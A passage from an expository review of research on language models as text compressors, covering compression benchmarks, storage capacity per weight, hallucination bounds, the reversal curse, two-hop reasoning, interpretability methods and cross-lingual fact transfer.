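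The remaining delay is harder to remove because a decompressor has to recover each token before the model can predict the next, whereas a compressor already has the whole text and can process many positions at once. Yan and colleagues tried predicting six tokens at a time, which made decoding a single stream of text up to 5.7 times faster but made the compressed output two to three times larger. Their best results were only 2.4 to 2.7 times smaller than those of xz, so this gave up most or all of the benefit. They also cite an economic analysis in which, at current prices, the savings in storage take years to cover the cost of the computing.

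These drawbacks rule out LLMs for most everyday compression. Compression is still useful as a measurement, because a slow model's log-loss is just as informative as a fast one's.

### Outside English

The best-known results are for English, but Haddadi and Teahan tested a small Llama model with 1 billion weights on 100 MB files in eight languages (*Comparing Text Compression Capabilities of Large Language Models with Traditional Compression Algorithms*, 2026). The last column shows how much larger the LLM's output was than the best conventional compressor's.

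| Language | Best conventional compressor | Small Llama model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (Wikipedia) | 21.5% | 28.0% | +30% |
| Chinese | 25.8% | 40.3% | +56% |
| Spanish | 22.6% | 35.5% | +57% |
| German | 21.3% | 39.0% | +83% |
| French | 16.8% | 32.3% | +92% |
| Arabic | 13.2% | 32.2% | +143% |
| Farsi | 13.3% | 34.2% | +157% |
| Hindi | 8.8% | 32.2% | +265% |

On average, the LLM did 23% worse than the best conventional compressor on three English files and 85% worse on the seven files in other languages.

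The LLM lost even in English, which is odd because ts_zip wins easily there with a model a sixth of the size. The method probably explains much of this. Haddadi and Teahan stored the model's weights at only 4 bits each to fit it into their graphics processor's memory. To save computing time, they also recorded only the rank of each correct token in the model's list of guesses and compressed the ranks with bz2. A rank discards the model's confidence, so a first guess with a probability of 99% counts the same as one with 20%. The English result therefore reflects this shortcut more than how well LLMs can compress text.

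The gap between languages is more informative, but part of it may come from the choice of files. The test used only one file for each language other than English, and the Hindi file consists of very simple short stories. A conventional compressor can exploit repetition across much of such a file, while the LLM can use only a short window of text. But further training on each file helped the LLM much more in these languages than in English, cutting its rate for Hindi from 32.2% to 25.9%. This supports the researchers' explanation that the model had been trained on too little text in them.

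In another experiment, they put the English Wikipedia file into a simple cipher, replacing each letter with a different one and using the same substitutions throughout. The conventional compressors did as well as before, because the patterns in the file were unchanged. The LLM's compression rate worsened from 28.0% to 63.4%. Most of its success on English therefore depended on already knowing English words, and it could not work out the cipher to use that knowledge. Chinchilla's results on photographs show that a much larger model can adapt to unfamiliar data, but this small one adapted badly.

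### Compression and benchmark scores

If good compression reflects useful learning, better compressors should also do better on tests. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, examined this with 31 public models and 12 benchmarks. They gathered about 100 million characters of text for each of three abilities:

- web pages, to go with tests of knowledge and common sense;
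- Python code from GitHub, to go with programming tests;
- mathematics papers, to go with tests of mathematical reasoning.

The researchers collected text from June to October 2023 so that most of the models would not have trained on it, although a few came out in 2024. They measured bits per character and gave every model the same amount of preceding text.

The correlation between bits per character and average score was −0.93 overall, −0.94 for both knowledge and programming, and −0.95 for mathematics. A correlation of −1 would put every model on a straight line, with scores rising as the number of bits falls. Llama 1 with 7 billion weights compressed web pages to 0.629 bits per character and scored 49.4 on the knowledge tests, while Llama 2 with 70 billion weights compressed them to 0.527 and scored 63.1.

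Compression predicts an ability well only when the text matches that ability. When Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with compression of web pages, or knowledge scores with compression of code, the correlation was much weaker. This fits with how log-loss counts every bit equally. A model can get much better at predicting web pages without learning any mathematics, whereas it gets better at predicting mathematics papers partly by learning mathematics. The result therefore supports several separate links between particular kinds of text and particular skills, and the "intelligence" in the paper's title is an average of test scores.

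Better compression does not always go with higher test scores. Jamba, a model with 52 billion weights, compressed Python better than the 6.7-billion-weight DeepSeek Coder but scored 35.1 on the programming tests, while DeepSeek Coder scored 46.6. The researchers suspect that DeepSeek Coder was trained on material resembling the tests.

They found stronger signs of this in Alibaba's Qwen models, which gave suspiciously high probabilities to the text of two mathematics benchmarks, and they left all three Qwen models out of the mathematics correlation. This was reasonable, but it made the correlation look stronger. Recalculating it from the published scores with the Qwen models included gives about −0.89. The largest Qwen model compressed mathematics papers almost exactly as well as a specialist model called Llemma 34B, at 0.415 and 0.416 bits per character, yet it scored 58.1 to Llemma's 42.3.

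### Why the correlation does not show cause

Models with more weights, more training data and more computing power tend to compress better and to score higher, so compression and scores could be correlated only because both improve with scale. Comparing models of similar size removes part of this problem, though their training data still differ in amount and quality. Among the seven general-purpose models with 6 or 7 billion weights, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.81 for knowledge. This suggests that size isn't the whole explanation, but seven models are very few, and the correlation weakens to about −0.67 without the strongest of them, Mistral 7B.

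Huang and colleagues cite other studies that found a similar relationship within single families of models, or at successive points in one training run. These studies hold more things constant, but a model learns many things at once during training, and its loss on plain text may only indicate how far training has progressed. To test for cause, researchers would need to change how well a model compresses while keeping its size, training compute and exposure to test-like material the same, then check whether its scores change.

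The correlation is still useful for prediction, even if compression doesn't itself make models more capable. Anyone comparing two base models could learn a good deal by measuring how well each compresses new text. Such text is easy to collect, developers can't train on it in advance, and Huang and colleagues found that about 3 million characters were enough for a stable result.

Compression is much less useful for predicting the abilities of the systems people use in 2026. Huang and colleagues tested only base models because post-training teaches a model to answer questions, which makes it worse at predicting arbitrary text. They also assumed that post-training adds little ability, a common view at the time. That is harder to defend now that developers get much of their improvement from post-training, which may not improve compression at all.

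## Training experiments on what models store, lose and combine

Most developers do not publish the text their models trained on, so when one of those models answers a question correctly, outsiders can't tell whether it worked out the answer or had already seen it. Researchers can remove this doubt by training a model on invented facts and then asking about them. These experiments give much stronger evidence that models store facts than that they combine them.

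### How many bits fit in a weight

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of imaginary people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, main subject and employer. The size of a fact in bits depends on how many values it could have taken. A birth date chosen from 67,200 possibilities takes log₂ 67,200 ≈ 16 bits, and a university chosen from 300 takes about 8. A whole biography, excluding the person's name, takes about 47 bits.

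They trained networks from scratch on these biographies and used how accurately each network reproduced the facts to calculate the minimum information it must have stored. This minimum was about 2 bits per weight for networks of many shapes and sizes. Reaching it required about 1,000 exposures to each fact, usually in varied wording. With 100 exposures, a network stored about 1 bit per weight.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings instead, which have no pattern to learn. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, which makes 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If a trained network can encode a string in 300 bits, it has memorised the other 404. As the researchers added strings, the total a network memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Increasing the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised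 the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

The two estimates differ partly because they count different things. Allen-Zhu and Li count only facts, although their networks also had to learn how English biographies are phrased. Morris and colleagues count anything that makes an exact sequence easier to predict, including fragments that nobody could retrieve by asking a question. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the two results as a range of 2 to 4 bits, which is fine as a rough guide even though they measure different quantities. The training set-up also affects the estimate. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a similar test on random data that gave only about 0.78 bits per weight for its own small transformers.

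Multiplication shows what each figure would imply for a model with 8 billion weights, which takes up 16 GB at two bytes per weight.

| What the network stores | Bits per weight | Capacity of 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Facts met about 1,000 times | 2 | 2 GB |
| Facts met about 100 times | 1 | 1 GB |
| Facts met about 100 times, among seven times as much junk text | 0.05 | 0.05 GB |
| Random strings (Morris and colleagues) | 3.6 | 3.6 GB |

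Two gigabytes would hold the invented biographies of more than 300 million people. Allen-Zhu and Li also estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, so an 8-billion-weight model would have room for both. Their estimate for real text is a guess, and the junk row shows how much less a model could store in practice. Adding a special marker to the start of every useful passage cut the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The name of a reliable website might serve the same purpose.

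Morris and colleagues point to a model of this size that trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight it could keep one bit for every 520 tokens it read. (They measured capacity on networks with at most 20 million weights, so this extends their result 400-fold.)

### What happens when the space runs out

Morris and colleagues repeated their test with real web text, which a network can predict by learning general patterns as well as by memorising. The networks memorised small amounts of text. As the information in the text approached a network's capacity, its predictions on new text got worse, but once the information exceeded that capacity, the predictions improved quickly. One explanation is that a network that can't store every passage has to store what the passages have in common. This is some of the most direct evidence that pressure to compress can produce general knowledge.

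When trained on enough text, the networks completed passages from their training data no more often than passages they had never seen. But the researchers had carefully removed duplicates from that data. If a famous speech appears on thousands of websites, a model may well store it word for word.

A network may also fail to store information that it didn't need for its predictions during training. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, trained models of 20 million to 750 million weights on the same quantity of text from long books, and varied only the window, which is the amount of text a model can process at once. Scores on questions answered from memory rose until the window reached about 2,000 tokens and then fell. If the information needed for the next prediction is usually in the preceding pages, storing it in the weights improves the prediction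 less. These models were small, but developers have been lengthening the window for years, and a model that relies on documents in its window performs worse without them.

### The blurry JPEG

In a February 2023 essay for the *New Yorker*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web. He began with a photocopier at a German building firm that saved memory by storing a single copy of patches that looked alike. It printed a floor plan on which three rooms of different sizes were all labelled 14.13 square metres, and the copy was sharp, so there was no smudge to warn the reader. Chiang argued that a chatbot's inventions are errors of this kind. In his view, the model keeps the gist of the web and fills the gaps with something plausible, and because it rephrases everything, people mistake the loss of detail for understanding.

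He granted that the best way to compress a million sums would be to learn arithmetic. He concluded that GPT-3 had not learned it, because it got only about a tenth of five-digit additions right. That was a fair test of a model from 2020, but it is weak evidence about later ones. His main comparison, of an LLM to a JPEG, fits the storage figures well, except that a JPEG blurs the whole picture, whereas an LLM tends to keep what its training text repeats and lose what is rare. For example, an LLM usually gives Einstein's birthday exactly right because the date is repeated so often.

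Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, also treat an LLM as a lossy compressor, one that discards whatever does not help it predict. They measure this with a quantity called the information bottleneck, which an ideal lossy compressor would make as small as possible:

I(X; Z) − β · I(Y; Z)

X is the text so far, Y is the text that follows and Z is the network's internal representation. I is the information two variables share, and β sets the weight given to information about Y. The team followed the open model OLMo 2 7B through its training. Its representations first gained information about the text that follows, then slowly lost information about the earlier text once the loss had nearly stopped falling. A version with 1 billion weights never properly went through the second stage. Across 47 open models, the ratio of I(Y; Z) to I(X; Z) had a correlation of 0.52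 with average scores on six benchmarks.

The "forgetting" here concerns the text the network is currently processing, not which training documents remain in the weights, so it supports Chiang's picture only indirectly. Most of the estimates also consider only one or a few tokens at a time.

In *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), Shani, Jurafsky and colleagues tested whether LLMs and people compress information in the same way. They used data from older psychology studies on how people sort things into categories and how typical they find each member. For example, people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. The LLMs' groupings broadly matched the human categories, but they captured typicality much less well. By the researchers' measure, the models compressed more efficiently than people, who kept distinctions that an efficient summary would drop. Efficient compression may therefore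 conflict with forming human-like concepts.

### Why rare facts produce confident errors

Models invent things partly because they lack storage space, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that a base model with unlimited storage and error-free training text would still do so.

Kalai and colleagues use birthdays as their main example, because no pattern connects a name with a date. When a base model starts a sentence about the birthday of someone missing from its training text, it has learned what birthdays look like, so it gives every date a probability of about 1/365, picks one, and is wrong 364 times out of 365. They estimate how often this will happen with a method that goes back to Alan Turing, in which the share of items that occur exactly once in a sample indicates how much the sample has missed. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text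 appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The exact bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

error ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of facts that appear once, m is the number of possible wrong answers and N is the number of training examples. With s at 20%, m at 364, N at 100 million and δ at zero, the minimum error is 18%.

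The last term, δ, measures how far the model is from being calibrated. A calibrated model's more confident statements turn up about as often as they should. Prediction training pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could lower its log-loss just by rescaling its probabilities. The errors are therefore a consequence of predicting well. A base model could avoid them by always answering "I don't know", but it would then predict text poorly, because people seldom write that. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already made this argument for a simpler case.

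Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it has had limited success because of how benchmarks are scored. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore gains 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining to answer. If a wrong answer lost it a point, guessing would lose 0.4 points on average, so they want benchmarks to state such a penalty in their instructions. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

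The account of base models is convincing for arbitrary facts, but the account of post-training is more of an argument about incentives. It places rather little responsibility on developers, and three of the four researchers work at OpenAI. A company can penalise confident mistakes in its own training without waiting for public benchmarks to change. Kalai and colleagues themselves say that such errors are inevitable only in base models, since a program that looked answers up in a database and otherwise declined to answer would never make one.

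### Facts that work in only one direction

A model can store a fact in its weights and still fail to retrieve it. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented statements such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, always with its two parts in the same order. They then gave the model each part and asked for the other.

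| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% correct | 0.1% correct |
| Name, then description | 50.0% correct | 0.0% correct |

In the second group, the correct name was no more probable than a random one when the model was given the description. Using larger models, adding more data and including other facts stated in both orders made no difference. The models could reverse a statement that was in the prompt, so they were capable of the logic.

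The researchers found the same asymmetry in GPT-4's knowledge of real people. With ten attempts at each question, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the child from the parent only 33% of the time. This is probably because people write "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" far more often than the reverse. The test is less conclusive than the first because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on.

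Later work traces the problem to the direction of training. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that training on one order leaves the weights needed for the other order at zero. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that models in a controlled test had learned what an inverse relation means, and that the failures largely went away when the training data contained both orders. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, got a similar result by training on each text forwards and backwards while keeping names intact. GLM, which has a different training objective, scored about 80% on a reversal test where Llama scored 0%, according to *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023).

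These remedies may not give a model a single stored fact that it can use in both directions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that a model could answer a reversed question only if training had made it predict the entity that the question asks for. Inside the network, the two directions seemed to be stored more as separate entries than as one shared entry.

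The reversal curse therefore persists in 2026 wherever a model trains from left to right on facts stated in only one order. It should affect the largest systems mainly on obscure facts, since their training text will contain well-known ones in both orders. None of these experiments measures how often that happens.

### Two facts learned apart

"Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" is a two-hop question because the model has to get from the song to John Lennon, and then from him to Yoko Ono. Models answer many such questions, but a single training document may have contained the whole answer. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ruled this out with invented characters. One training document might state that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked the model where Russ's spouse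 was born.

They trained Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on 693 such chains. For 450 of them, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, so the models could learn to combine facts. The test used the other 243. All four models recalled the separate facts and did well when they could write out their reasoning first, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

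The researchers then varied where the facts came from, using Llama 3 8B.

| Source of the two facts | Immediate answers |
|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | Chance level |
| Both invented, in the same training document | Better than chance |
| Both invented, in the prompt | Better than chance |
| One invented, one real and already known | About 20% correct |

In the last case, the model might learn that an imaginary woman's favourite programming language is Scala, and then have to say who created that language. It knew over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it should have scored around 64% if it had combined them perfectly. It scored about a third of that. This is still good evidence that a model can take two steps internally, because no document could have contained the answer.

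The order of the layers probably doesn't explain the failures on its own. Information passes through a network's layers in one direction, so a model can't look up the second fact in time if it sits in an earlier layer than the first. But chance should put the facts in the right order about half the time, and accuracy was far below half. Training the first fact into the early layers and the second into later ones didn't help either. Balesni and colleagues suspect that a network stores "Hay" as an answer in a form unsuited to looking up other facts about Hay. When the model writes the name down, it reads the name back as ordinary input and the difficulty disappears. Their explanation fits the earlier findings summarised in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), in which models often retrieved the linking name but did not use it in later layers.

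The weakness persists in newly trained models. Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which the prompt contained all the facts needed. It gave three people's birth years and said that three others were each born in the same year as one of them. Guessing would score 33.3%. The models tested had up to 8 billion weights and a trillion tokens of training. Among the designs tested, only the largest transformers beat guessing, at about 50%, and 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage. A trillion tokens is little by current standards, and Balesni and colleagues saw signs that the gap on real-world questions may shrink as models grow. Commercial systems that reason in writing before they answer would often avoid the problem.

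### Inferring a fact that no document states

In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues set a task that looks harder, yet models did better at it. They trained GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about the distance between "City 50337" and well-known cities at least 2,000 km away. A single distance places the city on a huge circle, and it takes several to identify it as Paris. The training data did not include this fact, and at test time the model had to answer with no distances in its prompt and no written reasoning.

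| Training examples | What the model had to infer | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Distances from an unnamed city | Which city it is | Named it 56% of the time |
| Single flips of a coin | How biased the coin is | Its probabilities separated a 70% coin from an 80% coin in 22 of 24 trained models |
| Inputs and outputs of a function | The rule, such as x + 14 | Wrote out most of the simple rules |
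| Outputs from either of two unnamed rules | Which two rules | Poor, but better than chance |
| Whether the sum of several hidden 0s and 1s is odd | Each hidden value | Gave the right value an average probability of 80% |

A model needs at least 122 flips to tell the two coins apart with 90% confidence, so it must have pooled evidence from many separate examples. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both. Training on the examples worked better than putting up to 200 of them in the prompt, although the models were not allowed to reason in writing about the examples in the prompt. These are old models and narrow tasks, and the researchers doubted that models of the time could infer more complicated hidden facts.

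This probably worked because thousands of examples all push the weights the same way. Linking "City 50337" to what the model has already stored about Paris is a simple way to predict every distance at once, and the model can then use that information to answer questions about the city's food. Combining two newly learned things was much harder here as well. When the researchers asked for one learned function applied to the result of another, accuracy was only 6 percentage points above their baseline, even though the models had been trained to do this with other functions.

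### When stored facts combine

A model can combine facts without writing them out if training linked the new fact to something the model had already learned well, as with Scala and Paris, or if the two facts appeared side by side in the training data. It does worst with two unfamiliar facts from separate documents, which is the most important case for knowledge synthesis. In the earlier example of the drug, the protein and the disease, a model may have stored neither finding if each appears in only one obscure paper. If it has stored both, it still needs two hops, from the drug to the protein and from the protein to the disease. When the paper names the disease before the protein, the second hop reverses that order.

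Written reasoning removes much of this difficulty, and so does a search that puts both papers in the prompt. Both work best when something indicates which facts belong together. A question about Russ's spouse identifies the fact to look up, but nobody asking for a new treatment can name the protein that links the two papers. The distance experiment is closer to the treatment case because no one told the model that the city was Paris, but it provided about 5,000 clues to each answer.

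## Whether models share one representation across languages

Suppose the paper about the drug is in English and the paper about the disease is in Chinese. A model that stored each one in a form tied to its language could not connect them, even if it remembered both. The synthesis claim therefore depends on models storing what they learn from different languages, code and formal notation in a common internal form. Researchers have found such a form for simple, common concepts, but models often know an obscure fact in one language and fail to recall it in another.

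### Reading a network and changing it

At each layer of the network, every token has a vector of several thousand numbers, which the next layer updates. Researchers compare two vectors by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. They can also turn a vector into words. An LLM's last step multiplies the final vector by a table W, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies this step early, to the vector h from a middle layer:

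lens(h) = softmax(W h)

The most probable tokens give a rough reading of what the vector represents at that point.

A single neuron in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, so researchers also look for features. To find them, they train a second network to imitate part of the model using far more units, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these units, or features, respond to one recognisable thing, such as smallness, and researchers label each one from the passages that activate it.

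Like the probes in the maze experiment, these methods can't show whether the network uses what they find. To test that, researchers change a vector while the model is running, for instance by swapping one feature for another, and check whether the output changes as they predicted.

### From "petit" to "grand"

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. For the French prompt, the computation runs roughly like this:

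1. Early features register that the text is French, partly from the opening quotation mark, and others register the size meaning of "petit".
2. The word "contraire" activates features for antonyms, which respond in other languages as well.
3. The antonym features change what the attention mechanism picks out, and this activates features for saying "large" in any language.
4. Features specific to French turn "large" into "grand".

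The overlap between the three prompts was large but incomplete. The team identified 27 features in the multilingual part of this process. Twenty were active for all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence to appear in all three simplified diagrams.

The interventions are more convincing than the count. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the antonym features with synonym features taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt. When they replaced the "small" features with "hot" features, also from English, it gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language. Replacing the early language features changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. However, the synonym swap only began to work at about four times the features' normal strength, and the researchers used six times.

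To see how general this was, they compared the features active on paragraphs and on their translations. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, and Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese. Jermyn and Gurnee later found, in *Features & In-context learning*, that the overlap increases with the length of the text and that spurious activations might be inflating it. The original method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. The published examples, which are successes, show that the shared mechanism exists in one model but don't show how often models rely on it.

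Other work suggests that shared representations across languages are not unique to Claude. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found them in models trained on different proportions of English and other languages. It also found that altering a small set of features in the final layers could change the output language.

### A hub for languages, sums and code

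In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024), Wu, Yu and colleagues proposed that LLMs process many kinds of input in one common space, much as some neuroscientists think a single brain region combines information from the senses. They took 5,260 English sentences with their Chinese translations and found that a sentence's vector was closer to its translation's vector than to the vectors of unrelated sentences, mostly in the middle layers.

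They then used the logit lens on Llama 3 as it read Chinese text. From about layer 17 until layer 31, near the end of the network, the vector was closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word. In Baichuan 2, which was trained mainly on Chinese, the intermediate vectors for English text were closer to Chinese words. BLOOM, whose training data was more balanced, had no dominant language in its middle layers. The nearest tokens there were mostly meaningless symbols, yet translations still had similar vectors. The shared representation therefore doesn't have to be English, though English words seem to be the nearest tokens when English dominates the training data.

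The same pattern appeared with sums and code. The vector for "5+3" was close to the vector for "five plus three", and closer to the vector for "two plus six" than to those for sums with other totals. When Llama 2 was about to fill in an argument of a Python function, the vectors in its middle layers were closer to the argument's English name, such as "start" or "end", than to the expression in the program.

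Wu and colleagues tested whether the models used these representations by adding vectors for English words partway through the computation.

| Input | English words used | Intended effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish or Chinese text | "Good" and "Bad" | Change the sentiment of the continuation | About as effective as using words in the text's own language |
| A sum such as 4=1+3 | Neighbouring numbers, such as "two" and "three" | Write 2 in place of 3, then add 1 to keep the sum correct | Over 90% success at best |
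| The Python call range(end) | "start" and "end" | Write range(0, end), which has the same meaning | Up to 67% success |

The result for sums is particularly good evidence of shared meaning, because after printing the smaller number, the model went on to add 1 to make up the difference.

The evidence about code is narrower, covering only commas in lists and the arguments of single functions. Wu and colleagues found that the match between a whole function and its English description was often too loose to produce similar vectors. A shared representation of "start" therefore doesn't imply a shared representation of what a program does, and only tests of the finished code can show whether a model has translated a request correctly.

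They also compared sentences with formal descriptions of who did what to whom. The vector for "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" was closer to the correct description than to one with the names swapped, although both descriptions contain the same words. BLOOM did little better than chance on this test.

### When a representation is present but unused

The Jacobian lens, a newer method, gives a clearer view of the middle layers than the logit lens, which assumes that a vector means the same thing in every layer. That assumption is roughly true only near the end of the network. To build the Jacobian lens, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), measured how a small change in a middle-layer vector alters the final vectors, averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts, and used the average to translate between layers. The lens then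 lists the words that a vector tends to make the model say, now or later.

Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a Chinese prompt asking for the opposite of "small". In the middle layers, they found the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer and the word "Chinese". When they replaced "big" and "bigger" with "long" and "longer", the model answered with the Chinese word for "long".

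Another of their experiments shows why interventions are necessary. They gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" while it read a question about the passage. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and it still detected an inserted French sentence. Across eight such passages, the lens detected the name of the language about equally often in every task, but changing it affected only the tasks that involved naming the language or reasoning about it.

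The intervention showed that the model didn't use this representation of Spanish to write Spanish, although anyone who had only read the vectors would have concluded that it did. Information about the language must therefore exist in at least two forms. Even a successful intervention shows only that a representation can affect an answer, and doesn't rule out other routes.

The lens can also read only a small part of a vector as words. Gurnee and colleagues split the vectors for individual concepts into a readable part and a remainder, and found that the readable part typically made up only 6–7% of the variation. Yet when they swapped that part for another item's, the new item became one of the model's five most probable answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. Most similarity measures compare whole vectors, so they may give a lot of weight to material that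 has little influence on such answers.

### Whether different models converge

Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that the representations in different capable models are becoming more alike, which is a separate claim from languages sharing a representation within each model. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that this Platonic Representation Hypothesis treats images, text and sounds as projections of one underlying reality, and that models approximate the statistical structure of that reality more closely as they improve. The name refers to Plato's theory that the things we see are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

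Two models' vectors may have different lengths and use different coordinates, so researchers usually compare which items each model places close together. For each item i in a set of n, they list its k nearest neighbours in model A and in model B, and average the overlap:

alignment = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

If two models each have ten neighbours for "violin" and four are the same, their alignment score for that item is 0.4. Huh and colleagues reported that alignment increases with capability, even between text models and image models.

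Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that two artefacts can inflate scores like this. First, the score expected by chance depends on the length of the vectors. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and keep the best match. Two models with 32 layers each give 1,024 pairs, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores will be higher than a typical one. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items to measure what scores chance alone would produce, then corrected for it. The trend towards greater similarity in the overall arrangement of items largely disappeared. The models still agreed on which items were close neighbours, but *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that they did not agree in the same way on how far apart those neighbours were.

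Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied this month in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can itself remove the overall trend when researchers apply it to the best match over many layers. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. So far the results support a modest version of the hypothesis, in which different models tend to represent the same things as similar.

This does not show that the models have discovered the structure of reality, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) criticises that inference on philosophical grounds. A simpler possible explanation is that developers train their models on much the same web pages.

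For practical purposes, it matters more whether one model can use another's representations. Drexler's proposed store of language-independent vectors would be much more useful if later models could use the vectors stored by earlier ones. Agreement between two models about which items are neighbours doesn't guarantee that one can use the other's vectors. A better test is model stitching, which connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and checks whether the combination still works. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes it as a rigorous test of whether two representations are interchangeable.

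### Facts that stay in one language

If a model stored facts in a form common to all languages, it could learn a fact in German and state it in Korean. Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ECLeKTic* with 384 questions based on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages. For example, only the German Wikipedia had an article on Tobias Meister, the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. The researchers translated every question into the other 11 languages and asked models to answer without searching.

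The transfer score is the share of the questions a model answered correctly in the original language that it also answers correctly in another language. The first column of figures can be calculated from the other two.

| Model | Correct in the original language | Correct in both languages | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 64% | 41.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 38.8% | 67.0% |
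| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 34.4% | 60.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 8.7% | 40.3% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 9% | 1.6% | 17.2% |

Even the best of these models failed to transfer about a third of its knowledge when the language changed. The true share may be greater, because a fact with no Wikipedia article in Korean may still appear elsewhere on the Korean web. The problem was recall, not comprehension, since the transfer score of Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 62.3% to 96.0% when Goldman and colleagues put the relevant text in the prompt.

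A controlled experiment avoids the assumption about Wikipedia. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) removed all Persian text about certain people and things from a model's further training, then tested the model in Persian on facts it had seen in English. The transfer score was 39.9%, on a test where a model without the knowledge would get about 26%. The paper describes the transfer as limited at most.

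Newer models have improved, but not evenly. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash. They first showed that the transfer score is misleading. A model that answers every question correctly half the time in every language transfers perfectly, yet it scores only 50%. Their alternative compares success rates question by question and fits a line through them:

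success rate in the other language ≈ m × success rate in the original language

A value of 1 for m means that changing the language costs nothing. By this measure, the median for school mathematics rose from 0.90 in older models to 0.97 in newer ones, and the median for academic multiple-choice questions rose from 0.75 to 0.93. The team found no comparable progress on ECLeKTic. (Their method could group a new model with the old ones if it fitted better there, and for the academic questions it did so with Opus 4.7. They report that progress also appears when they divide the models strictly by date.)

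Methods of reasoning therefore seem to transfer between languages much more easily than individual facts do. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes earlier work with the same result. In that work, reasoning that needed no stored facts transferred almost perfectly and used many of the same neurons in each language.

### Where the fact gets lost

Much of the difficulty arises between languages with different scripts. Across Bajpai and colleagues' models, m averaged 0.79 on ECLeKTic when the two languages shared a script and 0.62 when they didn't. Script made little difference on the other two tests.

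Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, reached a similar conclusion with five models that reason before answering. After allowing for each model's reading ability in each language, they found that a correct answer was 12 to 13 percentage points more likely when the two languages shared a script. Whether the languages belonged to the same family made no significant difference once they accounted for script.

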